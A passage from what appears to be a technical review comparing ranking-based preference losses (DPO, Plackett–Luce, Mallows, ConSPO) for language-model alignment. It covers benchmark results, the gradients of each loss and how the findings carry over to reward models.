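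| Data and loss | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst, DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 1.5 |
| Top two, split into pairs, DPO | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 11.5 |
| Top two, Plackett–Luce | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 3.5 |
| Top two, Mallows | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 3.5 |

Splitting rankings into pairs gave the worst results here, but in LiPO it matched the Plackett–Luce loss. The poor result may come from how the pairs were batched rather than from the pairwise loss itself. Ranking the top two of five responses implies seven pairs, and training took nearly eight times as long as with one pair, so the program evidently processed each pair as a separate example. Processing pairs this way made InstructGPT's reward model overfit. LiPO instead computed the loss for a whole list at once.

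The Mallows loss made more difference than the longer rankings. It comes from a model in which a response's chance of being chosen depends only on its place in the true order, not on the size of the score gaps. For a single choice, Tang and Feng's smoothed version is

loss = c(x) · Σ σ( s(rival) − s(preferred) )

where the sum runs over the rivals and c(x) is larger for prompts on which preferences are more consistent. The push on each pair is proportional to σ(Δ) · (1 − σ(Δ)), which is largest when the scores are equal. If the model scores the rival 5 points higher, this factor is only 0.007, while the pairwise loss gives a push of 0.99. The Mallows loss thus largely ignores labels that strongly contradict the model. This protects it from mislabelled pairs, but also makes large mistakes hard to correct.

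A model trained with the Mallows loss on only the best and worst responses had a 48.7% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, slightly higher than with Plackett–Luce on the top two. Ranking the top one, two, three or four of the five responses gave win rates of 51.2%, 53.0%, 52.6% and 51.1%. Ranking the top four, which determines the full order, was therefore no better than identifying only the best response. Tang and Feng suggest that lower ranks are harder to judge and add noise.

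The gains over DPO also depend on how the models are evaluated. Plackett–Luce loses its advantage once the win rate accounts for length. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Arena-Hard, DPO scored 25.9%, the Mallows loss with the top two 25.8%, and Plackett–Luce 24.9%.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, October 2026) reports results more favourable to Plackett–Luce. It compares the two losses on three models, training for the same number of steps with each, and measures how well the likelihoods of five responses match the target ranking. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rank correlation rose from 0.100 with pairs to 0.113 with Plackett–Luce, and on the other two models it rose from 0.042 to 0.047 and from 0.448 to 0.453. With five runs per loss, the first result is unlikely to be due to chance. But a ranking of five covers ten comparisons,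 so if batch sizes were equal, the Plackett–Luce model learned from more data in each step.

Their own losses improved the correlation on Qwen2.5-0.5B much further, to 0.149 and 0.165. Like NCA, these losses act on each response's score instead of on differences between scores. This again suggests that the shape of the loss matters more than the choice between pairs and rankings. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) replaces strict rankings with a graph of preferences and reports better results than pairwise and whole-ranking losses on mathematics and programming.

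### ConSPO

A contrastive loss can also replace the usual reinforcement learning objective when a program can check the answers. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) introduces ConSPO, which does this without human rankings. The language model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and a checker marks each one right or wrong. A one-against-the-rest loss, multiplied by its temperature, then compares each correct solution with all the incorrect ones. As in PRO, a solution's score is its average log probability per token. The loss subtracts a small margin from each correct solution's score, and this margin grows during training.

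The standard method, GRPO, weights all correct solutions to a problem equally and all incorrect ones equally, regardless of their current scores. On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, ConSPO averaged 44.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.0% for GRPO and 42.8% for the best of the other methods. Replacing the softmax with a plain difference in scores lowered ConSPO's average to 42.7%, while removing the margin lowered it only to 44.1%.

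According to the paper, the softmax directs training towards hard negatives, but its temperature of 10 makes this effect small. If one incorrect solution scores 0.5 higher than another, it is pushed down only about 5% more. The gain may instead come from the weight on each problem. With one correct solution among eight and nearly equal scores, ConSPO's total upward push is about 0.88, against 0.33 for the plain difference. With seven correct, the figures are 0.50 and 0.33, so ConSPO puts more weight on the problems that the model usually gets wrong.

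### What carries over to a separate reward model

These losses use scores in the same way whether the scores come from a reward model or from a language model's probabilities, so findings about how a loss uses a ranking should carry over to reward models, at least in direction. In LiPO, all pairs and Plackett–Luce performed almost equally well, which fits the small difference that theory predicts for reward models. Separate pairs worked poorly in RCPO, as they did for InstructGPT's reward model. The benefit of keeping several worse responses, preferably varied ones, should also carry over, because a reward model has to score poor responses during PPO.

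LambdaLoss and the Mallows loss would be easy to try on a reward model, but their advantages may not transfer. LambdaLoss gives little weight to the bottom of the list. That may not matter for a language model that only needs to write good answers, but a reward model also has to tell a bad answer from a worse one, especially early in PPO. The Mallows loss might help more with human labels than it did here, because the rankings here came from a reward model and so contained no careless slips or contradictions.

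The problem of falling likelihood does not arise in reward models. A reward model's score is a single number with no underlying probability, so lowering every score for a prompt does not make the preferred response less likely. The constant C(x) that causes trouble in DPO is harmless here because it changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy for PPO. NCA therefore loses its main advantage in a reward model, where its loss would mostly fix the zero point of the scores, as the penalties in InternLM2 and CheemsRM do. PRO's supervised term loses its purpose for the same reason.
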